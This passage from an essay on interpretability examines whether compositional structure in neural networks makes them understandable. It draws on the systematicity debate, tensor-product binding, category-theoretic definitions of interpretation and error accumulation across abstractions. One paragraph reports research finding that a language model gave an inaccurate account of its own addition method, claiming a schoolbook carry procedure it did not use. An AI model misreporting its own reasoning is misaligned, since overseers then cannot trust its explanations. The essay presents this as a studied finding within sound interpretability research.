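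Some critics denied the starting point, that thought is systematic, or said they did not understand the claim. *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the claim by explaining what systematicity is. Most replies that matter for interpretability accept that thought is systematic but dispute the dilemma.

### The missing observer

The argument is about what a system can do and why, and none of its steps involves an outside observer examining the system. This is easy to miss because the examples are so easy to read that anyone can see the A in A&B.

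Suppose an engineer replaces every symbol on the tape with an arbitrary code number and changes the machine's rules to match. The machine still draws the same inferences, and its expressions still have constituents that cause what it does next. But someone who could read the old tape now sees only strings of digits. The machine's systematicity does not help them interpret those digits, just as a patient's ability to think that the girl loves John does not help a neurologist find that thought in the patient's brain.

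A Classical system has more than premise 1 requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that the physical counterparts of the symbols, and the relations between them, must cause the system's behaviour. A system that contains structured expressions but runs without using their structure doesn't count as Classical. So premises 1 and 2 hold for a Classical system divided into its symbols. This doesn't establish premise 3, because a symbol can affect the system's behaviour whether or not anyone knows what it stands for.

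As in the rebuilt loan model, labels don't help here. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a network makes the same transitions whatever labels its designer gives the nodes.

### Parts inside the whole and parts one can get back

Van Gelder (1989) argues in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* that the dilemma overlooks a class of representations. He distinguishes two ways to build a complex representation from parts.

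In concatenative compositionality, the whole literally contains its parts. The expression P&Q contains P, and a written sentence contains its words. Logic, programming languages and, for the most part, natural languages work like this.

Functional compositionality requires only that there are general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. Van Gelder's example uses Gödel numbers, which encode logical formulas as single whole numbers. Let the sign for "not" have the number 3 and the letter P the number 5. The formula "not P" then gets the number

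2^3 × 3^5 = 8 × 243 = 1944

To decode 1944, one counts how many times it divides evenly by 2, which is three, and then by 3, which is five. The counts 3 and 5 stand for "not" and P. Neither digit appears in 1944, and Van Gelder remarks that nothing in it has the flat top of a written 5.

This condition is stronger than Montague's in one respect, because Montague's does not require that the parts be recoverable from the whole. For example, the truth value of "Caesar conquered Gaul" depends on the parts of the sentence, but nobody can recover Caesar from the value "true".

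Van Gelder found functional compositionality in several networks of the time. Jordan Pollack had trained one of them to store sequences as patterns of activity over a layer of units. The network reliably returned the items in the right order, but careful analysis of the patterns revealed nothing that could count as a copy of any item. Van Gelder summarized the point as "representations of structure need not be structured representations", at least in the Classical sense.

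Such patterns still have a structure of their own. Van Gelder notes that patterns with a similar grammatical make-up tend to lie close together as points in space. A network could in principle exploit these similarities, which would give connectionists a basis for explaining systematicity without Classical symbols. He admits that connectionists had "scarcely begun" to build the processes that would do this.

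### John, Mary and four numbers

Smolensky (1990) gives the most precise version of this reply in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, which he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved one. Each filler and each role is represented by a vector, or list of numbers. Smolensky binds a filler to its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, an operation called the tensor product. He then adds up the bindings to represent the whole structure.

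Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1). Let the lover role be (1, 0) and the loved role (0, 1). To keep the example small, suppose that the network represents only who loves whom, so that it needs no vector for the verb. With one row for each number in the filler and one column for each number in the role, "John loves Mary" becomes:

```
John as lover     Mary as loved     John loves Mary

    1   0             0   1              1   1
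    1   0      +      0  -1       =      1  -1
```

Multiplying the final grid by the lover role (1, 0) identifies the lover. It keeps only the left column, (1, 1), which represents John. Multiplying by the loved role gives (1, −1), which represents Mary. The grid for "Mary loves John" has the same two columns in the opposite order.

Smolensky proved that the fillers can be recovered exactly if each role has one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). The roles may overlap, but then the key for a role is no longer the role vector itself. If the loved role were (1, 1) instead of (0, 1), the grid would have 2 and 1 in its top row and 0 and −1 in its bottom row. Multiplying by the lover role (1, 0) would give (2, 0), which is John and Mary added together. The correct key is (1, −1), which cancels the loved role and gives John again.

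With the original roles, John is still easy to see, because the left column holds the lover and nothing else. But this depends on the choice of role vectors. Call the four numbers in the grid a and b (top row) and c and d (bottom row), and replace them with four others:

p = a + b + c + d

q = a + 2b + c + d

r = a + b + 2c + d

s = a + b + c + 2d

This is the same as multiplying (a, b, c, d) by a matrix that has an inverse, so no information disappears. The four possible sentences then look like this:

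| Sentence | a, b, c, d | p, q, r, s |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 2, 3, 3, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 1, 1, −1, 1 | 2, 3, 1, 3 |
| John loves John | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Mary loves Mary | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 1, −1, −1 |

Anyone who knows the matrix can undo it and recover the lover as (4p − q − r − s, r − p) and the loved one as (q − p, s − p). For 2, 3, 3, 1 this gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), so John loves Mary. But none of the new numbers stands for John, Mary or either role. All four change if "John loves Mary" becomes either "Mary loves Mary" or "John loves John".

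The scrambling need not affect what the network can do. The next layer normally begins by multiplying its inputs by weights, and those weights can include the inverse matrix. Smolensky similarly argues that, if each unit's activity is just a weighted sum of its neighbours' activities, whole networks with one unit per item behave exactly like networks that spread every item over many units, with a few qualifications. The equivalence fails for networks with nonlinear units, and even in linear ones, local damage has different effects. Deleting one number in the original grid damages either the lover or the loved one, but in the scrambled version, setting p to 0 in "John loves Mary" turns the lover into (−7, 3) and the loved one into (3, 1), so neither is recognisable.

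Smolensky's scheme also covers representations that are easy to read. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English, received seven letters at a time. It had a separate pool of input units for each position, with one unit per letter in each pool, so an observer could read the input by checking which units were active. This too is a tensor product, with the simplest possible fillers and roles. Smolensky describes the general case, by contrast, as "visually opaque". Both follow the same rule of composition, so the rule can't explain why NETtalk's input is readable.

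An observer without the matrix would have to search for a decoding, and the results on alignment maps show that such a search can easily produce parts that the network does not use. The parts in this example exist by construction, but nobody knows in advance whether a trained network has such parts.

### Whether a recoverable part can be a cause

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, objected that constituents of this kind cannot explain what a system does. When a Classical machine writes A&B, it also writes A, so A is there to affect the next step. A network in the state 2, 3, 3, 1 need not contain John's pattern (1, 1) anywhere. An observer can calculate the pattern from the state, but that does not make the pattern a cause of what the network does.

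Two hypothetical networks show what is right about the objection. Both receive p, q, r and s and have to name the lover. The decoding network computes 4p − q − r − s and r − p, and outputs the person with that vector. The table network lists the four states above with the correct name for each. One can recover John from either network's input, and both networks name the lover correctly in all four sentences. Even interventions that swap John and Mary would not distinguish the networks, because the table contains every possible result of a swap.

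Now let Sue be (2, 1). "Sue loves Mary" gives 3, 4, 4, 2. The decoding network gets (12 − 10, 4 − 3), which is (2, 1), so it can identify Sue once someone adds her vector to its list of names. The table network has no entry for this state and would need a separate one for every sentence about her. So a recoverable part can be useless to the system that contains it. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a theory that has structured representations, but no process that uses the structure, to "having the can but not the opener".

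But the example also suggests that the objection is too strong. In the decoding network, the answer depends only on the lover in the sentence, although no single unit holds the lover. On the interventionist view behind causal abstraction, this is enough to make the lover a cause. Fodor and McLaughlin could insist that only the four numbers are causes and that "the lover" is an observer's summary of them. The disagreement would then be about whether a cause can be spread over many units. People who interpret networks generally assume that it can, since even a rotated axis mixes many neurons. To answer the objection, they still have to show that later layers use a part that they can recover.

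Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that connectionists would have to explain why systematicity is a law, so that minds that lack it do not occur, and not just show that a network can be systematic. Smolensky later said that he had solved the problem in principle with vectors that encode Classical trees. Fodor (1997) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that the solution still did not work.

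### Classical systems with gaps

The demand for a law is a problem for Classical systems too. A machine could have only one grammatical rule: a sentence consists of a name from list 1, the word "loves" and a name from list 2. List 1 would contain only "John", and list 2 only "Mary". The machine would build its sentences from constituents and process them by their form, so it would be Classical. It could represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John.

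To exclude such machines, one has to add that the same names can go in both positions. Human languages do seem to work this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have one internal structure as subjects and another as objects. But this fact about children doesn't follow from the definition of a Classical system.

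Werning (2005), in *Right and Wrong Reasons for Compositionality*, similarly concludes that systematicity has less to do with compositionality than with semantic categories, which are roughly classes of expressions that can replace one another. The machine with two lists is compositional but lacks a single category of names.

The philosopher Robert Hadley pointed out that Classical and connectionist theories each imply systematicity if one adds suitable assumptions, and he concluded that both explain it. In *The Systematicity of Inference*, Aizawa (2003) agrees that both can imply it but concludes that neither explains it. He argues that a theory can imply a fact without explaining it, and that both theories rely on arbitrary assumptions to get the right result. In *The Systematicity of Cognitive Representations*, another chapter of the same book, he reaches the same conclusion about people's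 ability to have related thoughts. One reply is that many accepted scientific explanations could not meet such a high standard.

Even those who find the standard too high can accept the point about the two lists, that the architecture permits systematicity but something else has to ensure it. Compositional architecture likewise permits understandable mechanisms without ensuring them, as the two versions of the loan model showed. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked connectionists for a mechanism that enforces systematicity. Anyone who promises readable models can expect to be asked what enforces readability, and a model's having parts is not enough to enforce it.

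### From systematic behaviour back to mechanism

One could also argue in the other direction, from behavior to structure. Today's language models recombine words with great fluency, and if a model behaves systematically, perhaps it must work by combining parts, which researchers then only have to find.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three claims that are easy to confuse in this argument. Process compositionality means that a system carries out the steps of a compositional analysis. State compositionality means that one could analyse the structure in this way, whether or not the system does. Outcome compositionality means only that the inputs and outputs look compositional. The phrase "better late than never", for instance, has a compositional analysis, but people who use it may have memorised it. Behavioural tests directly establish only outcome compositionality.

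Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that one could build a network with a separate node for every thought and ensure that each node has its counterpart. Such a network would behave systematically without having any constituents. The table network does the same for four sentences. But a thousand names allow a million sentences about who loves whom, and if a model trained on a few thousand of them handles all the others correctly, it is probably not using a table. Systematic behaviour is therefore better evidence of a compositional mechanism when the model must handle many combinations that were not in its training data.

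Earlier networks often failed such tests. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to turn commands like "walk twice" into actions like WALK WALK. When they split the commands randomly between training and testing, the networks got over 99 percent right. In a harder test, the training data contained "jump" only by itself but other verbs in many combinations. The best network then got only 1.2 percent of the new "jump" commands right. The networks had looked systematic on the random split only because the test commands were so similar to the training commands.

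In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni reduced the error rate on the "jump" test to 0.22 percent or less. They used standard transformer components but changed the training, giving the network a long series of small tasks that each required it to infer from examples what the words meant in that task. Without this training, a basic transformer made at least seven times as many errors across their benchmarks. Even with it, the network failed every time on commands that required longer outputs than those it had trained on. The result supports the view that architecture permits systematicity without ensuring it, since most of the improvement came from the training.

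None of these scores shows how a network reached its answers. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Apoorv Khandelwal and Ellie Pavlick (2025) examined how language models answer questions that require two steps. For example, a model could give the birth year of a book's author by first identifying the author and then recalling the year. They found that models able to do each step separately could not always do both together. They also examined the middle layers with the logit lens, a method that converts a layer's activations into words as if the layer were the model's last. The intermediate answer appeared in some cases, but in others the model answered correctly without any detectable trace of it. This was most common where a linear map took the representation of the question's subject directly to that of the answer.

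A model may store the author in a form that the logit lens does not decode, as with the scrambled numbers above, so the absence of a trace is weaker evidence than its presence. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that one kind of mechanism produces all correct answers to two-step questions.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added interventions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin. The researchers found intermediate features that represented Texas, and when they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much better evidence of process compositionality than the correct answer alone, because it shows that the model used the intermediate step. But they also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account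 was incomplete even for this one question.

Their study of addition shows the risk of guessing a model's parts from its behaviour. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. Both the correct sum and the model's explanation would have led an observer to look for a carried digit, but the researchers found the two paths instead.

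## Formal definitions of a compositional interpretation

A model can compute with real parts that nobody knows how to interpret, so Premise 3, that a person can understand each part, needs separate support. The most explicit attempts to provide it use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. Tull and colleagues define what it means to interpret a model's parts, and Gauderis and colleagues add ways to check an interpretation and measure its quality. Neither group proves that people can understand the parts of any particular model, but their definitions show what someone would have to supply for that to be true.

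### Models as string diagrams

Both groups draw the wiring of a model as a string diagram. This is the loan rule, read from bottom to top:

```
        decision
           |
         [ C ]
         /   \
      [ A ] [ B ]
         \   /
          copy
           |
      application
```

Connecting the output of box f to the input of box g combines them in sequence, written g ∘ f. Placing them side by side combines them in parallel, written f ⊗ g. The loan rule is then C ∘ (A ⊗ B) ∘ copy.

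These diagrams are as exact as formulas and need less bookkeeping. Suppose f followed by h runs on the left, while g followed by i runs on the right. We can write this row by row, as (h ⊗ i) ∘ (f ⊗ g), or column by column, as (h ∘ f) ⊗ (i ∘ g). *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) points out that the algebraic law equating these formulas is unnecessary in diagrams, because both formulas give the same drawing, in which only the connections matter.

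In Tull and colleagues' formal definition, the boxes of a compositional model can stand for ordinary functions, random processes or operations on a quantum computer. The map from diagrams to these processes, written ·, has to preserve both ways of combining boxes:

g ∘ f = g ∘ f

f ⊗ g = f ⊗ g

Category theorists call a map like this a functor. Once the modeller has chosen processes for the basic boxes, these equations determine what every diagram built from those boxes does, as premise 1 requires.

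### Interpretation as an addition to the model

Tull and colleagues illustrate interpretation with a small model of how slippery the ground outside a house is. The season determines how much it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. The rain and the sprinkler determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is.

An abstract interpretation gives names to wires and boxes, such as "rain" for a wire or "average rainfall" for the box that leads to it. It depends only on the diagram, so one could write it before choosing the functions. A concrete interpretation gives meanings to the values and functions. On the sprinkler wire, 0 means "off" and 1 means "on", and on the rain wire, a positive number r means r millimetres. The same number can mean different things on different wires, so a concrete interpretation has to take the wire into account.

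Either kind of interpretation can be partial. If every wire and box has a name, Tull and colleagues call the interpretation complete and the model compositionally interpretable. These models include the usual examples of interpretable models, such as decision trees and linear models, as well as causal models with named variables. Tull and colleagues deliberately leave "human-friendly" undefined, so the researcher, the user or whoever receives the explanation has to decide which names qualify.

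Transformers show why Tull and colleagues deny that compositional structure implies interpretability. They draw a transformer's encoder as a string diagram, with boxes for the word embeddings, the attention heads (components that pass information between words) and the later layers. Each attention head is itself a diagram of smaller boxes. The input words have meanings, but by default the internal spaces and maps have none. A researcher might later discover that one head tracks a feature of grammar and name it accordingly, which would make the interpretation less partial without changing the diagram.

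Premise 3 is true of compositionally interpretable models by definition, but the definition doesn't establish whether a given model is compositionally interpretable. Tull and colleagues doubt that researchers will be able to interpret networks completely after training, since there is no particular reason for networks to use human concepts. They recommend building interpretable models from the start where the stakes justify the effort, or making a network behave approximately like an interpretable model.

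The definition is also easier to satisfy than it looks. If someone labels every wire and box of the rebuilt loan model with the old names "income test" and "history test", the interpretation is complete, even if the names are wrong. A name has to agree with the function in its box only where someone has interpreted that function, and here nobody has. Tull and colleagues clearly want more than labels, and they say that compositional interpretability is especially useful when the interpretation is concrete. For the loan model, a concrete interpretation would mean finding out what the 512 numbers stand for.

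*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) offers a rival definition in the same mathematical language. It gives a general recipe for combining processes into models, but the resulting models are only potentially interpretable. To be actually interpretable, a model must also satisfy certain symmetries relative to a particular reference user, meaning that some things must stay the same under certain changes. Interpretability therefore depends on the user, so a diagnostic model whose parts a cardiologist understands may not be interpretable for her patient.

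### Names that have to fit the functions

Gauderis and colleagues make the agreement between names and functions central. They use two maps into human terms. The structure-based interpretation I_S explains each component of the diagram, and the behaviour-based interpretation I_C explains the function that a component carries out. The two must satisfy

I_S = I_C ∘ ·

This means explaining a box directly must give the same result as looking up its function and explaining that. Suppose the first box in the loan model's diagram is labeled an income test, but an analyst finds that the function inside outputs yes for almost everybody. The two explanations differ, so the condition fails, and the bank has to correct the label.

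But the condition doesn't require the explanations to be informative. As Gauderis and colleagues point out, one could describe every component as "a mathematical function", which would be correct but useless. They therefore add a requirement called compositional faithfulness. It builds on a distinction between two kinds of faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer.

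Gauderis and colleagues ask for a match in every component that the interpretation explains. From the explanation of a box f, it must be possible to reconstruct a function close to the real one:

d(f, I_C*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε

Here I_C* is the reconstruction, d measures the distance between two functions, and ε is the largest error the user will accept. The description "a mathematical function" fails this condition because one can't reconstruct an income test from it.

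A printout of all 512 weights and the threshold passes the faithfulness test with no error. Gauderis and colleagues require explanations to use human-interpretable terms, but like Tull and colleagues, they don't define these, so the printout is excluded only if someone decides that its terms don't qualify. Faithfulness excludes explanations that are too vague, but the printout is precise and still doesn't help the loan officer. Excluding it on principle requires a measure of how hard an explanation is to understand.

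### The cost of an explanation in bits

The measure that Gauderis and colleagues choose is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. Among the explanations that are faithful enough, they prefer the shortest. They split the length into two costs:

L(M, I_S) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I_C)

The representation complexity L_rep measures how much description it takes to specify the wiring and the function in each box. The interpretation complexity L_int measures how much description it takes to connect these functions to terms the reader understands. L_int depends on the reader's concepts and goals, while L_rep depends only on the model and the code used to write it down.

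Researchers can try to lower the total by redrawing the diagram. Gauderis and colleagues call this a refinement if the model as a whole still computes the same function, at least approximately, and a compressive refinement if the representation complexity also doesn't increase. Their example is a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies which of two animals is present and which of two colours it has. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire. A single box containing all the weights takes 2,096 bits, while a diagram in which the animal and colour parts share an intermediate box takes 1,824. If the colour part receives only its own 32 features, the total drops to 1,744.

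Disentangling the colour part should make the classifier easier to understand as well as shorter. But compression can make a model harder to understand. Suppose a small lending model takes 120 bits to describe and only 10 more to interpret, because its parts track income and missed payments. A refinement merges these parts into one feature and shortens the description to 80 bits. The new feature mixes income, missed payments and the age of the account in a way nobody has a word for, so interpreting it takes 60 bits.

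| Cost in bits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | 120 | 80 |
| Interpretation | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 130 | 140 |

The refinement saves 40 bits of representation but adds 50 bits of interpretation, so the explanation is worse. Under the parsimony criterion, a compressive refinement improves an explanation only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. An analyst who has worked with the merged feature for years might need only 15 bits to interpret it. Her total would fall to 95 bits, so the same refinement would improve the explanation for her.

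The criterion just rearranges the definition of the total, but applying it is harder because there is no agreed way to measure interpretation cost. Even in the animal example, Gauderis and colleagues calculate only the representation cost and then state, plausibly, that separating the two parts does not raise the interpretation cost.

They also prove that the total is an upper bound on the minimum length of the explanation. Because I_S and I_C agree, interpreting the model's function gives the explanation. Describing the result of a procedure never takes more bits than describing the procedure and its input, and describing the model's function never takes more bits than describing its parts and their wiring. Together, these steps give the bound. But lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity it bounds. If a refinement reduces the total from 130 to 120 bits, the shortest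 possible explanation could still have grown from 70 bits to 90.

Improving the score can also undermine premise 2, that the parts in the explanation are the ones that carry out the model's computation. Gauderis and colleagues compare methods by how closely the new diagram has to follow the original. Researchers who keep the architecture's own units, such as attention heads, miss any function spread across several units. Those who replace each component with a simpler substitute can trace every substitute back to its original, but they too miss patterns that span components. Attribution graphs, which trace influences between features through a whole model, only have to match the model's overall behaviour. They can capture such patterns, but a component of the original model may then have no counterpart in the new diagram.

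### Explanatory optimism

In practice, compression often makes networks easier to interpret, possibly because models succeed by using regularities in the world, many of which people also use to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this idea as a conjecture called the principle of explanatory optimism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model's computation depends on it but people couldn't grasp it even with good explanations and plenty of help. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Which systems these are depends on an "explanatory complexity class" that nobody has yet defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments that the conjecture is true and leave any proof or refutation to others. They do argue that interpretability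 research needs at least the weak form to be true, because researchers can't explain a model to people if most of its concepts are alien.

The conjecture would strongly support premise 3, because it would make alien concepts rare. But it doesn't follow from compositionality, and having a short description doesn't establish it either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

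Gauderis and colleagues build the hope into the code that they use to measure representation complexity. A code can give short descriptions to whatever its designer considers likely:

L_rep(M) = −log2 P(M)

A model with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to describe, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. If the designer gives high probabilities to models she expects to be easy to interpret, such as sparse or hierarchical ones, those models get short descriptions. Gauderis and colleagues call the code comonotonic if a model that is at least as probable as another never has a higher interpretation cost. With such a code, no compressive refinement can raise the interpretation cost, so all of them satisfy the parsimony criterion.

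This result follows from its assumption but adds little to it. The assumption excludes the refinement in the table above, where the shorter representation was harder to interpret. Checking that a code is comonotonic also requires already knowing which of any two models is easier to interpret, which the code was supposed to help determine. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in the animal example is not comonotonic, and they say that none of their formal results assume explanatory optimism to be true.

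Even a perfect code would guarantee only a shorter description. A description that shrinks from a million bits to 900,000 is still far too long for a loan officer to understand. Premise 3 requires parts that a person can understand, and no theorem in the paper gives a length at which that becomes possible. Gauderis and colleagues also acknowledge that standard measures of description length assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which makes these measures a poor model of people.

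### Ten parts that are almost right

Gauderis and colleagues claim that reconstructing each component "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". This is true if every reconstruction is exact, because putting the same functions into the same diagram gives the same result. But their definition allows an error of up to ε in each component, and later components can magnify the errors of earlier ones.

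Take ten boxes in a row, each of which doubles its input. Someone explains each box as "double the input and add 0.01". For any given input, this explanation is wrong by exactly 0.01. If the first box receives 0, the model outputs 0 at every stage. The explanation gives 0.01 after the first box, 0.03 after the second and 0.07 after the third, because each box doubles the accumulated error and then adds its own. After ten boxes the error is

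0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 0.01 × 1,023 = 10.23

If the bank approves applicants whose final score is above 5, the explanation predicts an approval where the model's score leads to a refusal. How much such an error matters depends on what the output is used for. For an input of 1, the model outputs 1,024 and the explanation gives 1,034.23, which may be close enough.

The result also depends heavily on how the parts treat errors:

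| What each later part does to an error | Largest error after ten parts |
|---|---|
| halves it | just under 0.02 |
| leaves it the same | 0.10 |
| doubles it | 10.23 |

These are worst cases, since errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. But to guarantee a total error of at most 0.01 with parts that double errors, each explanation would have to be accurate to about 0.00001. We can therefore infer little about the total error from a single tolerance for every part unless we also know how much the parts magnify errors.

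Gauderis and colleagues also allow users to measure d only over naturally occurring data, so the tolerance may not hold for other values. But when someone runs the explanation by itself, its second part receives the slightly wrong output of its first part. That value might never occur in the real model, and then nobody has checked the explanation's second part on it.

For approximate reasoning with diagrams, Tull and colleagues require a measure of approximation that is "respected by composition", so that a small change to one part of a diagram leads to a limited change in the whole. One of their examples is a model that reads an application word by word and updates an internal state after each word. If "employed homeowner" leaves the model in nearly the same state as "reliable", and "reliable" leads to a loan, it follows that an employed homeowner will get the loan too. This conclusion is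 safe only if the boxes that turn the state into a decision don't magnify the small difference. Tull and colleagues call arguments of this kind rewrite explanations, and say that researchers have yet to show they work in practice beyond simple interpretable models.

### Simplifying a model more than once

Errors can also build up when people simplify the same model repeatedly, for example by reducing a network to a small circuit and then the circuit to a short algorithm. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give an example with two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification ignores the second air conditioner, and the next ignores the first as well. They measured the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, with both machines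 at their highest setting. The errors of the two steps were 0.22 and 0.39, which add up to 0.61, but the error of the two steps combined was 1.52. The probability that the temperature would be above the lowest point on its scale fell from 39 percent in the original model to 0.01 percent in the final one.

With this measure, the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each step is arbitrarily small. Rischel and Weichwald therefore constructed another measure and proved that its total error never exceeds the sum of the step errors. In the air conditioner example, the new measure gives errors of 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 for the whole. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves a similar bound for a different measure, provided that the interventions at each level correspond to those at the next. Researchers can therefore keep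 the total error under control, but they have to choose a measure that allows it.

*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) shows that a simplified model can score perfectly on tests of its individual parts and still fail to match the real system as a whole. In a made-up example, X is a coin toss, and Y and Z each copy X directly. The simplified model gets Y right but treats Z as a separate coin toss. If a researcher sets X and looks at Y, the model matches the real system. If she sets Y and looks at Z, it matches again, because Z comes up heads half the time in both. But if she sets X and looks at Z, the real Z follows X and the simplified one doesn't, a difference that neither of the first two tests could reveal.

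### Explanations that do not combine

Some explanation methods fail to respect composition because they round numbers. *Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that explain a network with logical rules. The networks work with numbers between 0 and 1, and the methods convert these to "true" or "false", usually with a threshold of 0.5.

Their first example is the function min(1, x + y), a gradual version of "or". The inputs 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.4, which counts as false, while 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.6, which counts as true. But all four inputs are below the threshold for true, so the explanation in both cases is that x and y are false, and the same reason apparently leads to opposite results.

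Explanations that are each correct can give a wrong explanation when combined. Let f give 0.2 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for all others, and let g give 0 for an input of exactly 0 and 1 for anything larger. If we round outputs to 0 (false) or 1 (true), then "leaves its input unchanged" correctly explains each function for inputs of exactly 0 and 1. Together, the two explanations imply that applying f and then g also changes nothing, but f turns 0 into 0.2 and g turns 0.2 into 1, so the combined function turns false into true. The combined explanation is wrong because rounding f's output to 0 discards the 0.2 that g turns into 1.

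Fioravanti and colleagues call a function coherent if rounding its inputs first never changes its rounded output. They prove that combining coherent functions gives another coherent function, and that the rules for such functions combine correctly. For these functions, explanations of the parts are therefore guaranteed to combine into an explanation of the whole. This guarantee depends on what the functions do, so a diagram alone can't establish it.

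Many functions are not coherent. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that, for any repair method that leaves coherent functions unchanged, there is some pair of functions for which combining them and then repairing the result differs from repairing each one and then combining them. They avoid this problem by treating functions as equivalent if they have the same repaired version, and by always combining the repaired versions. The explanations can then be combined consistently, but they describe the repaired functions, which may differ from what the network computes.

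They tested one repair on a small network that had learned the gradual "or", using test cases concentrated where rounding causes trouble. The network classified 88.4 percent of these correctly. Without the repair, the rule for the answer "true" was "x or not x", which was right in 75.7 percent of cases but explains nothing because it is always true. The repair gave the explainer an extra input that marks the cases where rounding fails. The rule then became "x, or this is a marked case", and its accuracy rose to 83.8 percent. The new rule is more faithful, but a person who asks why her case came out as true may learn only that the usual rounding fails for it.

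## Understanding the parts and understanding the whole

Suppose a person understands every part of a model completely, so that no errors can build up when she combines her explanations. According to Premise 4, she can then understand the whole. People do seem to understand sentences this way. But for people to understand a whole, it is neither necessary nor sufficient that its parts and their arrangement fully determine it.

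### How people understand new sentences

English speakers can work out the meaning of new sentences but not of new words. Someone who has never seen "lugubrious" needs to ask what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual explanation in three steps: the sentence consists of parts put together by rules, speakers know the parts and the rules, and anyone who knows the parts and rules of an expression can understand the expression. The last step is the same as premise 4, except that it is about sentences instead of models.

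Anyone can observe that speakers understand new sentences. Semanticists treat this ability as a fact that needs explaining, and many think compositionality is the best explanation. They therefore argue from what people can do to what language must be like. The argument about models goes the other way, from a model's compositionality to people's ability to understand it. Even if the first argument succeeds, it doesn't support the second, and nobody has observed a comparable ability to understand new models.

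The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected that speakers do not need compositionality either. They need a procedure that leads from a sentence to its meaning in a finite number of steps, and this procedure can use the words themselves as well as their meanings.

In the toy language discussed earlier, a1 and a2 both mean 1, but a1b means 2 and a2b means 3, so the language is not compositional. Suppose its speakers learn that b adds one to the number written in the word before it. If they then meet the new word a7, which also means 1, they know immediately that a7b means 8. They can understand any number of new strings, although replacing a word with a synonym still changes the meaning of the whole.

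English may have similar cases. "Biblioklept" means book thief, but Carla might believe that book thieves steal without believing that biblioklepts steal. Hearers have no trouble understanding both belief reports. Some semanticists deny that one could be true and the other false. Others accept this and give up compositionality for such sentences, but keep step-by-step rules for interpreting them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, hearers also know what was said earlier in the conversation, what the speaker probably intends and what is happening around them. The meaning of a new sentence could depend on any of this, and hearers could still work it out.

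### Reading a game of chess

In chess notation, "Nb5" records that a knight (N) moved to the square b5. Anyone who understands "Nb5" and "Bf3" also understands "Bb5" and "Nf3". But "Nb5" does not specify which knight moved or where it came from. A reader who has followed the game can tell, because she knows where the pieces are and whose turn it is, but knowing the symbols alone is not enough. Szabó, who introduced the example, concluded that people can have a productive and systematic understanding of a notation that is not compositional.

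Pickel and Rabern (2022), in *Scorekeeping in a chess game*, defend the opposite view of the notation, that "Nd7" means only that a knight moved to d7. The symbols and their order do determine that meaning. The reader combines it with the rules, the starting position and the earlier entries, which she and the writer both take for granted. If only one black knight can reach d7 on Black's turn, she knows which one moved. If two can, the rules of chess annotation require the writer to add where the knight came from, as in "Nf6d7". Szabó objects that this widens the gap between what an entry means and what it conveys. Pickel and Rabern accept the gap because people easily bridge the same gap in ordinary conversation.

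Premise 4 does not depend on which account is right, because on both, identifying the move requires knowing more than the symbols and how they combine. Programmers rely on similar knowledge. A line of code that divides by the number of a customer's accounts looks unsafe by itself, since that number could be zero, but it is safe if an earlier step has removed customers without accounts.

### From transistors to a trained network

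A person can know all the parts of a system without understanding the whole. An engineer can learn how a transistor switches current, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write machine code for the processor, how to build a compiler that turns Python into machine code, and how to program and train a neural network in Python. She then knows the parts at every level and how they connect, but she still doesn't know how the trained network recognises a face or completes a sentence. Some AI safety researchers conclude that interpretability is not composable, meaning that we may be unable to interpret a system even if we can interpret its parts and understand how they are connected.

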